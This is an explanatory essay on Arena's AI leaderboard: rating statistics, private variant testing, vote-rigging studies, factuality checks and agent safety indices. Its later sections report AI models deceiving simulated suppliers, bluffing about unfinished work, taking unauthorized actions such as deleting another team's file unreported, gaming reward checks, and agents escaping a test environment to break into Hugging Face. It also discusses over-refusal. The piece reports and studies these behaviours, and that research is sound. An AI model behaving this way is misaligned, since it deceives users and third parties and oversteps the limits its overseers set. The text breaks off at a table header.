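To test the value of the data, the team trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model for the same number of steps. Only the share of training examples taken from Arena battles differed. They then compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. GPT-4o acted as the judge:

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
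|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, which is the 112% relative gain the paper highlights. An increase of 26 percentage points over 500 prompts is too large to be due to chance. If human voters had the same preferences as GPT-4o, the model would have gained about 204 points on Arena's scale.

Arena replied that the experiment involved no human voters, so it doesn't show that anyone can gain 112% on Arena itself. This objection is strong because the 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard's rankings and Arena's was measured on models that nobody had trained for the comparison. Training on Arena data may teach a model habits that GPT-4o rates more highly than people do.

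The paper also presents the nearly flat MMLU results as evidence that the gain is specific to Arena. But MMLU is only one multiple-choice test of knowledge, and a short round of training on conversations wouldn't be expected to improve scores on it, so the results are too weak to support that claim. Training on the questions people ask could make a model more useful to them as well as raise its score.

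The experiment shows that Arena data can make a large difference on prompts like Arena's, even in a small training run that didn't try to find the best data mixture. The team considers its estimate conservative because the largest companies have far more of this data. It remains unknown whether those companies train on it and how much it helps their models win human votes.

### The present rules against the five recommendations

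*The Leaderboard Illusion* ends with five recommendations, which the team sent to Arena before publication. Arena's policy of April 2026 adopts one of them fully:

| Recommendation | Arena's policy in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Not adopted. Arena reports private results only to the developer, which may also withdraw a variant during testing. |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Not adopted. Any developer may test several, "subject to our system's constraints". |
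| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Not adopted. Arena gives reasons for retiring a model but sets no shares. |
| Choose pairs by how much a vote would reduce uncertainty | Partly adopted. Sampling is "typically uniform", with exceptions. |
| List every retired model | Adopted. Arena keeps a public list. |

A developer can't stop the testing of a public model, so it has to choose among variants before release, when it can still drop one that scores badly.

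The preliminary label warns readers to wait for fresh votes, but it doesn't tell them whether the developer tested one variant or 27.

A limit of three variants would reduce the part of the winner's score due to luck from 22 points to 9. It would also reduce the winner's real advantage, from 35 points to 15 if the variants' true scores had a standard deviation of 20 points. Users would then more often get a version they like less.

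There is also a reasonable case against publishing every private score, since developers test unfinished models to learn from them and might stop if each failure became public. But Arena could publish the number of variants behind each release without revealing their scores. Readers could then judge how much luck to expect in the published score, and smaller developers could see how much testing their rivals do. The team also recommends disclosing this number, which seems the best compromise available.

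None of this would reduce the data advantage developers get from private testing. Arena shares conversations with developers when it tests their unreleased models, so each private variant gives its developer more prompts to learn from. These variants could appear in up to 80% of battles, because only 20% have to be between public models.

### Arena's income from developers

Since the dispute, Arena has started selling evaluations to the companies it ranks. LMArena's *AI Evaluations* introduced the service in September 2025. Customers receive detailed analyses of how their models perform with Arena's visitors, samples of those visitors' feedback, and guaranteed delivery dates.

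Arena's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) passed $30 million within four months, according to Sacra. In June 2026, Arena announced in *$100M in eight months* that the figure had passed $100 million. In October, investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, as reported in *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

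Arena's customers pay for the evaluations they use. Its chief executive acknowledged that this income is not recurring, unlike a subscription (Constantin, 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*). Sacra adds that Arena's growth therefore depends on how actively AI companies test and release models. This gives Arena a financial reason to avoid strictly limiting private variants or publishing private scores that would embarrass a customer.

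This is a conflict of interest, but it isn't evidence that Arena alters scores for paying customers. LMArena promised to evaluate all public models by the same method "regardless of any commercial interest", and none of the findings in *The Leaderboard Illusion* involve falsified votes. Meta tested its 27 variants six months before the service existed, so private testing can't have begun because of this income. Arena also has a commercial reason to stay neutral, because companies would have little use for a ranking that nobody trusted.

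Outsiders can check part of that promise. Arena publishes the code that computes its scores and a fraction of its votes, so researchers can look for errors in the method. But they can't see how many private variants each customer tested or how often Arena showed each one, which is where commercial pressure would most likely have an effect.

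## What other strategic moves can raise a rating?

Developers can manipulate ratings in ways other than private testing. Some chess players and online gamers do it by losing on purpose, choosing their opponents, or stopping when their rating is high. Arena's random, anonymous pairing prevents some of these tactics, but developers still decide which models enter, which version competes and, within limits, when a model leaves.

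### Losing on purpose

Under plain Elo, deliberately losing a game never helps a model's rating. With K at 32, a loss leaves the rating 32 points lower than a win would, and at least 95% of that gap remains after the next game.

Glicko-2, the successor to Glicko, is less safe. It adds a volatility number for each player, which rises when the player's results are erratic and makes later rating changes larger. *Opponent Indifference in Rating Systems* (Bodwin and Zhang, 2022) describes how players exploited this in Pokémon Go, which ranks them with a version of Glicko-2. A player first lost many games, until the system offered only weak opponents. The player then alternated wins and losses, which raised the volatility but left the rating about the same. A few wins then lifted the rating well above where it began.

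Volatility can greatly affect how many points a player gains from the same wins. In a simplified example, suppose K is 16 for a steady player and 100 for an erratic one, and both start at 1,500. After three straight wins against opponents rated 1,500, the steady player has 1,523 points and the erratic player has 1,630.

*An Elo-like System for Massive Multiplayer Competitions* (Ebtekar and Liu, 2021) reports that TopCoder's rating system had the same weakness. Ebtekar and Liu designed a replacement, Elo-MMR, and proved that a better result in any past contest always gives a player a higher rating today. They assumed that the contests each player entered, the other players' past ratings, and those players' order relative to each other all stay the same.

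The argument traces how one improved result affects a player's later ratings. Elo-MMR gives each player a performance score for every contest, set at the level where their wins and losses against the field balance. Turning a loss into a win raises that score. The player's rating is a kind of average of these scores, so it rises too. A higher rating going into the next contest slightly raises the next performance score, and so the improvement carries through to the current rating. In Glicko-2, a bad result can also increase the size of later gains, so the argument fails there. Elo-MMR avoids this problem because the uncertainty it assigns to a player depends only on which contests they entered, not on how well they did.

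Under a plain Bradley–Terry fit, a developer also can't raise its model's rating by losing on purpose, for example by serving bad answers for a week. The fit matches each model's predicted total wins to its actual total, so turning a win into a loss can't raise the model's score relative to any rival.

### Choosing opponents

In many online games, players can pick from a list of challengers or leave a match after seeing the opponent's rating. Bodwin and Zhang show what they can gain by doing so:

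expected gain = K × (real chance of winning − predicted chance of winning)

A correctly rated player gains nothing on average, whoever the opponent is. But ratings drift and players have good and bad days, so most players are somewhat overrated or underrated at any moment. The table gives the expected change per game under Elo with K at 32, if the opponent's rating is correct:

| Opponent's rating | Player rated 1,400 who is really 1,600 | Player rated 1,600 who is really 1,400 |
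|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | +9.0 | −9.0 |
| 1,600 | +8.3 | −8.3 |
| 1,800 | +4.8 | −4.8 |
| 2,000 | +1.9 | −1.9 |

A player can raise their rating by choosing opponents rated 1,500 when underrated and 2,000 when overrated, because the rating then rises quickly on good days and falls slowly on bad ones.

Bodwin and Zhang call a system "opponent indifferent" if a player's expected gain is the same against every correctly rated opponent. This works if K is constant and the chance of winning is a simple difference between two players' values:

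chance that x beats y = ½ + b(x) − b(y)

The expected gain is the real chance of winning minus the predicted chance. The opponent's value, b(y), appears in both and cancels out, so the choice of opponent doesn't affect the expected gain.

No such system can describe a game like chess. If each player in a chain beats the next 75% of the time, each step adds 25 percentage points to the first player's win rate. The first player then beats the second 75% of the time and the third 100% of the time, so the rate can't rise any further against a fourth. But in chess, a master can reliably beat an expert, who reliably beats a hobbyist, who reliably beats a beginner.

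Bodwin and Zhang therefore require indifference only between opponents who are reasonably well matched with the player. The rating system that Jeff Sonas proposed for chess in 2002 meets this weaker condition if K is constant. In that system, a player's predicted chance of winning rises in a straight line with the rating gap, up to 400 points. If each point of lead adds 0.1 percentage points, the underrated player in the table would gain 6.4 rating points per game against any opponent rated between 1,200 and 1,800.

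Bodwin and Zhang also proved the stronger result that only Sonas-type systems with a constant K make players indifferent between opponents who are misrated by the same amount. Their proofs cover systems that keep one number per player, use only the latest game in each update, and give the winner exactly the points the loser loses.

An AI developer can make little use of this move on Arena, because the platform draws both models at random and the developer can't decline a battle. But it can still add opponents by entering more of its own models.

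### Stopping while ahead

Under Elo, a player can keep an inflated rating by stopping after a lucky run. With K at 32, the rating of a player whose strength never changes typically wanders about 53 points from its correct value, even against equally strong opponents. Neither proof covers this strategy, because Ebtekar and Liu hold participation fixed, while Bodwin and Zhang consider the expected gain from a single game.

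A developer can similarly protect a lucky score by making its model unavailable, so that Arena retires it. But it has less to gain, because an Arena score based on 5,000 votes typically has a chance error of only about 5 points. A developer would rarely give up a product to keep an advantage of that size. Dropping a poor variant during private testing is a much smaller sacrifice.

Withdrawing an old model can also raise or lower the ratings of the models that stay, as in the earlier example where model B overtook A after D left. To exploit this, a developer would have to predict how voters' requests were about to change.

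### Entering many similar models

A developer can also publicly enter several nearly identical models and hope that one gets a high rating by chance. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies when this works. It assumes that the Bradley–Terry formula is exactly right, so a developer can exploit only chance. It also assumes that each developer wants first place on one or more rankings, such as all models, open-weight models or models below a certain price.

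Entering an extra copy of a model gives its developer another chance at first place, because the copy collects its own votes and may get a better score than the original. If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of first place. If one of them enters five copies, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or 36%.

The copy also slightly disturbs the other scores, which can help or hurt its developer. Hays and colleagues proved that the benefit outweighs this disturbance if there are enough models, enough votes per pair, and the model has a real but uncertain chance of coming first on a ranking its developer cares about. A model that is certain to win or lose gains nothing from a copy. More votes normally leave less room for luck, but here they also shrink the disturbance.

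To estimate the effect on Arena, Hays and colleagues took its scores from 1 January 2026 as the models' true strengths and simulated new votes. On the coding, expert and multi-turn rankings, where each pair had fewer than 30 votes on average, one extra copy raised some models' best rank by about 8 places. Gains were much smaller on the text ranking, which has more votes per pair. Models near the very top or bottom also gained little, partly because their scores were further apart.

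Measuring these gains in raw rank exaggerates their importance. With 5,000 votes each, the higher of two identical models' scores is only about 3 points too high on average. Arena's rank spread would usually show that such a model's range of ranks overlaps with those of the models it passed.

Arena requires every listed model to be available to the public, so entering exact copies of a model would be awkward. But ordinary releases can have a similar effect, because several closely matched models give a company more chances of a lucky high score than one does. On 22 November, Anthropic had six of the top ten text models, all scoring between 1,501 and 1,506, though nothing suggests that it released them for this reason.

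### Asking developers to rank their own models

Hays and colleagues propose a remedy called You-Rank-We-Rank. Each developer ranks its own models in advance. If a model then scores higher than one its developer ranked above it, the platform lowers the lower-ranked model's score.

Suppose a developer enters two copies of Elm and ranks copy 1 first. If copy 1 scores 1,487 and copy 2 scores 1,458, both scores stand. If the scores are reversed, the platform lowers copy 2's score to 1,458. Either way, the developer's best score is the one copy 1 earned. The second copy doesn't help because the developer had to rank the copies before knowing which one would be lucky.

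In the simulations, this removed nearly all the gain from copies, although some models could still rise by about two places. It also made the whole ranking more accurate, as long as developers ranked their models reasonably well.

A developer may have a reason to rank its models dishonestly. Suppose its closed model is slightly better than its open-weight model, but only the open-weight model has a chance of leading a leaderboard. If the developer ranks the closed model first and that model gets an unluckily low score, the platform will also lower the open-weight model's score. Ranking the open-weight model first avoids that risk. Applying the correction separately within each leaderboard removes the incentive, but two models could then appear in opposite orders on different leaderboards.

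Entering copies one at a time is a more serious problem. A developer could enter one copy, see its score, then enter another and rank it above the first, repeating this until a copy did well. Hays and colleagues leave this case for future work, but it matters because models on Arena arrive one after another. A platform can't forbid developers from ranking a new model first, since a new model often is their best.

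### How extra entries change other models' scores

If votes fit the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, adding a copy of a model changes other models' scores only by chance. Real votes don't fit it exactly, so a copy can change the order of two unrelated models.

Take the invented models again, in the version where Elm beats Ash in only 50 of 70 battles. Elm still beats Oak 60% of the time, and Oak beats Ash 80% of the time. Suppose every pair meets 100 times and someone adds copies of Ash:

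| Copies of Ash in total | Oak's wins | Elm's wins | Elm's lead over Oak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 131 | +29 points |
| 2 | 200 | 203 | +6 points |
| 3 | 280 | 274 | −9 points |

When all pairs meet equally often, Bradley–Terry ranks models by total wins. Oak beats Ash more often than Elm does, so each copy of Ash gives Oak more wins than Elm. With three copies, Oak ranks first even though Elm still beats it head to head.

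Oak's developer could therefore benefit from releasing weak models that Oak beats unusually often. The company's own older models are good candidates, because voters prefer the stronger of two near-copies more often than their scores predict. One or two extra entries should have little effect on a leaderboard with 427 models, but would have more in a category with few models.

Redundant prompts can distort scores in the same way, by giving one skill too much weight. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using 17 models and 500 difficult prompts, with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. After they added 250 copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro itself did badly, its Elo rank fell a long way.

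### Ratings from a game between models and prompts

Liu and colleagues propose ratings that ignore such copies. They treat evaluation as a game with three players. One picks a prompt, and the other two, called the king and the rebel, each pick a model to answer it. The king wants its model to win, the rebel wants the king to lose, and the prompt player wants to separate the two models clearly. A penalty discourages the rebel from picking the king's model.

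The method looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices (usually with some randomness) in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice. A model's rating is how much the king would gain or lose by switching to that model. Prompts that don't separate the strongest models have little influence, however many there are.

A game can have several equilibria, and the usual rule for choosing one starts by giving every option the same probability. With one copy of prompt A and four copies of prompt B, that puts 80% of the probability on B. Liu and colleagues use a measure that accounts for copies, so A and B get 50% each. In their test, Gemini 1.5 Pro stayed first after they added 500 redundant prompts. The method is guaranteed to work only for exact copies, although near-copies had a limited effect.

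The judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, also rated its own answers, and Liu and colleagues warn that it may favour them. The method would also be hard to use on Arena because it needs a result for every pair of models on every prompt. On the text board, that would mean more than 90,000 comparisons per prompt, while a visitor usually provides one.

Counting common requests more than once also makes sense. If a thousand people want help with emails, a score for everyday usefulness should give emails more weight than a request that only one person makes. Equilibrium ratings suit someone looking for a model without obvious weaknesses, while an average over real prompts is better for finding the model that most often satisfies Arena's visitors.

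### Planted votes

None of the moves described so far involve dishonest votes. Two studies from 2025 examined how dishonest votes could affect ratings, using simulations based on about 1.7 million past votes to avoid changing the live leaderboard.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), a collaboration between outside researchers and Arena's developers, found that raising a top-five model by one place took between 322 and 1,236 planted votes. Moving the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127. Models near the bottom had fewer votes and were easier to move. One rose four places with 381 planted votes.

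*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) simulated 20,000 planted votes for each of several lower-ranked models. A simple strategy raised the models by about 4 places on average, and a more efficient one raised them by about 10. The two studies define a planted vote differently, so their counts aren't directly comparable.

New models are especially vulnerable, because a few planted votes move a model's rating about ten times as far when it has 1,000 votes as when it has 10,000.

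Arena already had bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote and checks for malicious users, and it was adding logins and further bot checks. It said at the time that it knew of no real attempts to manipulate the leaderboard. These measures make cheating more expensive but can't prevent it, since someone with enough money could pay many real people to vote.

The researchers also tested several statistical defences:

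| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Suspend accounts that keep casting the same vote | Removed about 80% of the gain from one simple strategy |
| Compare each account's votes with those of ordinary users | Caught careless attackers but missed many who voted more like ordinary users |
| Publish slightly altered scores so that accounts relying on them stand out | Caught more attackers but made the public ranking less accurate |
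| Discard votes that contradict past win rates | Reduced the gains, but the most effective strategies still gained 6 or 7 places |

The last defence could also be unfair to new models. In its strictest form, it discards any vote against a model that had more than a 70% chance of winning based on past scores, which means a lead of more than 147 points. If a new model's first score was 150 points too low, its wins over equally good rivals would be discarded, and those are the votes needed to correct its score.

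### Investment as a strategy

The most expensive way to raise a rating is to build a better model. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, treat this as a game in which developers divide their spending between skills such as coding, mathematics and writing. Each developer wants to maximise:

average win rate against rivals, weighted by skill − cost of investment

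The developers face the same weights but differ in how well they turn money into each skill. Raman and colleagues assume that developers care about their win rate, although in practice many may care more about rank. A stable outcome is guaranteed to exist if the returns on extra spending diminish enough. There might be none if voters nearly always noticed the slightest difference in quality, because a trailing developer could always gain by overtaking the leader.

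Two developers that are equally good at producing every skill can settle on identical models. Developers with different strengths may specialise. In one example, two developers are each four times as productive as the other at a different skill, and each spends its whole budget on its stronger skill. But very different developers can end up with nearly the same mix of skills, so similar models don't prove that companies work in similar ways.

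Raman and colleagues then used Arena scores from March 2024 to September 2026 to compare how far a developer's best model trailed the strongest rival in a category with how much the developer's next leading model improved there. For every extra 10 points of deficit, the new model gained an extra 4.8 points. Some of this could be luck, since an unlucky score makes a model look further behind and then tends to recover. Correcting for that barely changed the result.

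Some of developers' strengths and weaknesses still lasted. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer did better than its overall strength would predict in every quarter, or worse in every quarter. Cohere's models, for example, were consistently better at creative writing than expected from their overall scores.

The top of the leaderboard also became more crowded. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between first and tenth place shrank by 53%, and the gap between first and fiftieth by 66%. These figures probably overstate how much developers caught up, because the list also grew. Fiftieth place was in the top 39% of the 129 models in Arena's public log up to August 2024, but is in the top 12% of today's 427.

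Usage spread out among developers over a similar period. Raman and colleagues examined traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives software access to models from many companies. Models within 150 points of Arena's leader handled 70% of the tokens. Between January 2025 and August 2026, the effective number of developers, which gives more weight to companies with larger shares, rose to 2.7 times its earlier level. OpenRouter covers only part of AI use, and the data can't show whether leaderboards caused any of these changes.

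The game does show how a leaderboard's mix of prompts can influence what developers build. With Arena's mid-2025 prompt shares, a model that improves by 10 points on coding gains about 2.6 points overall, while the same improvement in creative writing adds only 1.2. Ordinary chats include more coding, so counting votes from them probably increased the reward for investing in coding.

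## What does a high rank show about a model's quality and safety?

Gemini 4 Carbon's Arena score of 1,527 on 22 November estimated how often the site's visitors would choose its answers over those of the other listed models. The estimate covers the prompts those visitors wrote and excludes the measured effects of length, formatting and a few known biases. Showing that a model gives better answers or is safe to rely on requires evidence from outside the votes, though readers often infer both from a high score.

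### Do voters agree with experts?

Chiang and colleagues asked experts to judge a sample of Arena battles that users had already voted on. The original voters agreed with the experts 72–83% of the time, nearly as often as the experts agreed with each other (79–90%). But those battles matched GPT-4 Turbo against much weaker models, so the better answer was probably easier to spot than in a battle between two of today's leading models.

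High agreement also doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. Suppose experts would prefer the invented model Elm in 45% of its battles with Oak, and voters disagree with the experts in 21.5% of battles. If the disagreements are random, Elm's share of wins is:

0.45 × 0.785 + 0.55 × 0.215 = 47.2%

Oak still ranks first, though its lead shrinks from 35 points to 20. Now suppose Elm's mistakes are hard to notice. Voters overlook the better answer 5% of the time when it is Elm's, but 35% of the time when it is Oak's:

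0.45 × 0.95 + 0.55 × 0.35 = 62%

Voters still disagree with the experts in 21.5% of battles, but Elm now leads by 85 points. More votes would only make the wrong ranking look more certain. The ranking depends on which mistakes voters miss and whether some models make more of those mistakes than others.

### Popular answers and correct answers

False statements are one kind of mistake that voters often miss. In July 2026, Arena published a check of more than 2 million factual claims from about 170,000 battles on its text and search leaderboards. Answers on the text leaderboard contained five claims on average, and 87% of those claims were true. If errors were spread evenly, about half of all answers with five claims would include a false one, but errors probably cluster in some answers, so the real share may be lower. A careful voter would have to look up about ten claims per battle, and few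 people do that for an unpaid vote.

To check the claims, Arena splits each answer into single statements and keeps those that someone could verify online. AI agents then search the web and estimate the probability that each statement is true. Arena adjusts these probabilities using a set of claims with verified labels. The answer with the higher average probability wins the "factuality battle", and a wider gap counts as a stronger win. Arena then fits one set of scores to both kinds of result by minimising:

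(1 − w) × error on votes + w × error on factuality

It also adds a small penalty on the size of the scores. The weight w is 25% by default.

Arena found only a weak positive correlation between a model's popularity and its factuality. Most of the models that voters liked best lost points as the weight on factuality increased. Claude and Gemini models fell or stayed level, while OpenAI's GPT models and SpaceXAI's Grok models rose or stayed level. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell sharply. Google's most factual models were still the old Gemini 2.5 series, even though nearly every company's models had become more popular with voters over time.

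This is the best available evidence that a highly ranked model can still give wrong answers, because it comes from the same visitors and prompts as the votes. However, the fact-checkers are AI systems, and seven of the top ten text models on 22 November came out after the check. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) also defines a factual claim narrowly, as one that is true according to credible sources on the internet, so an answer can score well while leaving out a fact the user needed.

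Arena expects that giving factuality a weight of 25% will keep models that aren't factual from reaching first place, but this depends on the gaps between models. The combined score is roughly three-quarters votes and one-quarter factuality, so a model that leads by 30 points on votes loses first place only if it trails by more than 90 on factuality. The default leaderboard also doesn't include this correction, so readers have to turn it on.

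### Votes and tests of finished work

OpenAI's models show how far popularity and test results can diverge. In mid-November, no OpenAI model ranked above 23rd on Arena's text leaderboard, and the company's best score there was 1,485. GPT-6 Astra had been on the leaderboard since September, so its score was no higher than that and at least 22 points below Claude Opus 5.5's. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts that visitors would choose Opus in at least 53% of decisive battles between the two.

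Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test of legal work such as contract review and due diligence, gives the opposite order:

| Model | Score on legal work |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 41.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 32.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 31.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 26.5% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 26.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 23.7% |

The test requires a model to work out what a client needs and complete a long task that ends in a usable document. Most chats on Arena are much shorter, so voters could be right about chat while Surge AI is right about legal work. Surge AI also wrote the test and sells data to AI developers. Still, someone who used the text leaderboard to choose a model for contract review would have picked one of the weaker candidates in this table. Arena's own fact-check found that models were least accurate on legal and government tasks, where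 a visitor without legal training is unlikely to catch an error.

Even two measures of factual accuracy can lead to different conclusions. Arena found OpenAI's newest models generally more factual than Anthropic's. But Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) reports a "hallucination rate" of 54% for GPT-6.1 Sol, meaning that it guessed on 54% of the test questions it couldn't answer correctly. Its predecessor's rate was 60%. A model can be accurate on everyday topics and still guess when it doesn't know the answer. Arena's check mostly covers everyday topics, while the Artificial Analysis test was built to measure guessing.

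### What a refusal costs

A model that declines a dangerous request will usually disappoint the voter, who is the person who made the request. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) examined nearly 50,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena and separated refusals on ethical grounds from those where the model lacked the ability or information to answer. Voters chose ethical refusals about a quarter as often as ordinary answers. The penalty was smaller for highly sensitive prompts, such as requests for illegal content, so voters seem to accept some refusals. AI judges penalised refusals less than people did.

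If a model would normally win half its battles but refuses 2% of prompts that its rivals answer, and wins only an eighth of those battles, its overall win rate falls by 0.75 percentage points. We estimate that this lowers its Arena score by about 5 points, enough to lose several places near the top of the text board.

Some of that penalty is deserved, because models also refuse harmless requests. A visitor who asks how to kill a computer process has good reason to vote against a model that responds with a lecture on violence. We can't tell from a vote alone whether the refusal was correct. To avoid this problem, Wang and colleagues remove refusals from the Inclusion Arena data. This keeps a cautious model from losing points for a correct refusal, but it also hides when a model refuses too much.

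Arena's factuality ranking has a more careful rule. A model that makes no checkable claims ties with one whose claims are true and beats one whose claims are false. This rewards a model for not making claims when it doesn't know the answer. It doesn't reward a model for refusing to explain how to make a poison when the other model gives an accurate recipe, because the recipe's claims are true.

Independent testers have to measure that directly. Gray Swan, a safety company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in early December 2026. The tests include attempts to trick models into helping with chemical weapons. A single attempt succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Gemini 4 Neon. In an ordinary battle, the person making the request would probably have voted for the model that helped.

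Arena's visitors mostly want help with something, but crowds can still be useful for measuring safety if their task is to look for failures. Gray Swan also runs public contests in which people try to break anonymous models' safeguards. In one contest in November, 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts and succeeded in 2.8% of them.

### Harm that a voter can't see

Even a conscientious voter can judge only what appears on the screen. If a model claims to have tested its code, the voter may have no way of knowing whether it did. A model can also get a good result for the voter at the expense of someone else, who has no say in the rating.

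Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a test in which each model gets $500 and a vending machine, then has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. All three models deceived their suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had agreed. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 made a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol finished with the highest average balance, $14,428, so an owner who saw only the bank balance would have voted for it.

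The simulation ran only six times per model, and its suppliers weren't real, so it can't show how often these models would cheat an actual business. But it shows that task success and honesty towards third parties need separate measurements.

Prolific, the company behind the HUMAINE preference study, has also built a test for this kind of behaviour. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering honesty, safety, manipulation, robustness, scheming and corrigibility (whether a model accepts correction and oversight). The scenarios include conflicting instructions, simulated tools and pressure that builds over several turns. AI judges scored the behaviour, and Petrova and Burden checked those judges against human annotations. Even the best models had gaps in particular categories, so a good overall safety score can hide a specific weakness,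 as an overall Arena score can.

### Arena's signals from agent sessions

Arena has also begun to rank models without asking for a vote. Since June 2026, its agent leaderboard, Agent Arena, has ranked models on how they write code, search the web or produce documents for visitors. Arena described five signals at launch:

| Signal | What Arena counted | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
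| Confirmed success | The user's last click on "approve" or "disapprove" for a task | User |
| Praise against complaint | Whether messages of praise outnumbered complaints | User |
| Steerability | Whether the user accepted the fix after correcting the agent | User |
| Bash recovery | How many more commands the agent needed to get past its own error in bash, a command-line program | Computer |
| Tool hallucination | Whether the agent called a tool that doesn't exist | Computer |

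Arena assigns a model to each session at random. This matters because users who choose their own model may bring harder work to the one they trust most. With random assignment, the effect of a model on a signal is:

effect = the model's average result − the average across all models, each counted equally

If a model's users approve 62% of tasks and the average across all models is 55%, its effect is +7 percentage points. Arena corrects for some models being assigned more often than others and gives recent sessions more weight. It calculates each signal separately, then averages them.

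In one week, Arena recorded 160,480 tasks in 128,244 sessions, and about three-quarters of the sessions used at least one tool. Code writing was the largest category, with 17.5% of tasks.

These signals come closer to real work than a vote between two chat answers, but three of the five still depend on how the user reacts. Arena found that agents sometimes "bluff", which means they present incomplete work as finished instead of admitting the gap. A user who doesn't notice may click "approve", so bluffing can improve two of the signals meant to measure quality.

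Arena also redefined Steerability on 30 September because it had measured only whether models fixed a mistake after a correction. Under the old definition, a model that made 20 mistakes in 100 turns and fixed 18 of them would have scored 90%, while one that made two mistakes and fixed one would have scored 50%. The new version includes every turn that can be judged, so getting things right the first time also raises a model's score.

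Bash recovery had a similar flaw, since a model that never made an error earned no credit. Its simple error-detection rules also flagged some correct tests and empty searches as failures. In October Arena renamed the signal Bash Reliability, started counting failures per command and began using a language model to detect errors. Many models' scores shifted, and Arena published another update to the definitions on 18 November. Scores from June and November therefore measure different things, even if they have the same label.

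Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) shows how much a ranking based on these signals can differ from the text leaderboard. On the text leaderboard of 22 November, Gemini 4 Neon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 were within 10 points of one another, with Neon first. On that day's Coding Index, Fable 5.2 led with 1,487, followed by Opus 5.5 with 1,380, while Neon had a preliminary 1,327. The points on the two scales aren't equivalent, and coding is only part of what people ask about on the text leaderboard. Fable 5.2 also worked at its highest effort setting, taking an hour and costing $33.11 on a typical task, compared with 13 minutes and $4.55 for Neon.

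Another recent ranking uses no new votes but still has their weaknesses. According to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026), the AutoEvals it launched in July use reward models (AI systems that score answers) based on millions of past Arena preferences. A reward model that has learned from voters who miss false claims will probably miss many such claims too.

### The Alignment Index

None of the original five signals directly measured whether an agent stayed within its instructions and reported honestly on its work. On 8 October 2026, Arena introduced the Alignment Index for this purpose. It counts three kinds of failure in real agent sessions:

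- unauthorized actions, such as deleting files without permission
- false attribution, which presumably means crediting something to a source it didn't come from
- deceptive completion, such as claiming to have run checks that never took place

The first version compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions. Arena named GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest scorers and found that newer generations generally did better. It also found that even leading models failed in ways that had real consequences.

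The index covers failures that voters are likely to miss. It uses ordinary work that people brought to the site, and a model is less likely to treat such work as a test than it would an artificial scenario. But the sample is better for measuring common failures than rare ones. If the sessions were evenly divided, each model had about 3,300, so a failure rate of 1% would have a margin of error of about ±0.3 percentage points. That is precise enough to tell a careful model from a careless one. However, a model with no failures in 3,300 sessions could still fail once in every 1,100, which is worrying if the failure is deleting a company's database.

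The choice of judge matters too. Arena found in September that AI judges pick their own answers 70% more often than people do. If people picked a model's answer in 40% of comparisons, the same model as judge would pick it in 68%. Arena already uses a language model to identify bash errors. If a language model also decides which sessions contain a deception, it may flag fewer deceptions by models from its own family. The obvious safeguard would be to compare its decisions with those of human reviewers.

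The index also leaves out much of what people mean by safety. Its three signals don't cover flattery, manipulation, help with weapons, or how a model behaves when someone tries to corrupt it. GPT-6.1 Sol did well on the index but guessed on more than half of the questions it couldn't answer in the Artificial Analysis test.

### Votes, the index and tests of cheating

Gray Swan's tracker includes a test of reward hacking, in which an agent finds a shortcut to a high score instead of doing the job properly. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring program, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, a user asked an agent to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a 9,100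 MB file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the view that a model that takes shortcuts in tests is also a risk when more is at stake. Some evidence supports this. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) cites an August study by Anthropic in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. It also reports that in July, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

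Four current models have results on both the text leaderboard and this test. For Grok 4.7, the table gives the highest score of any SpaceXAI model on the text board in mid-November, because its own score can't have been higher:

| Model | Score from text votes | Alignment Index in October | Runs with cheating, Gray Swan |
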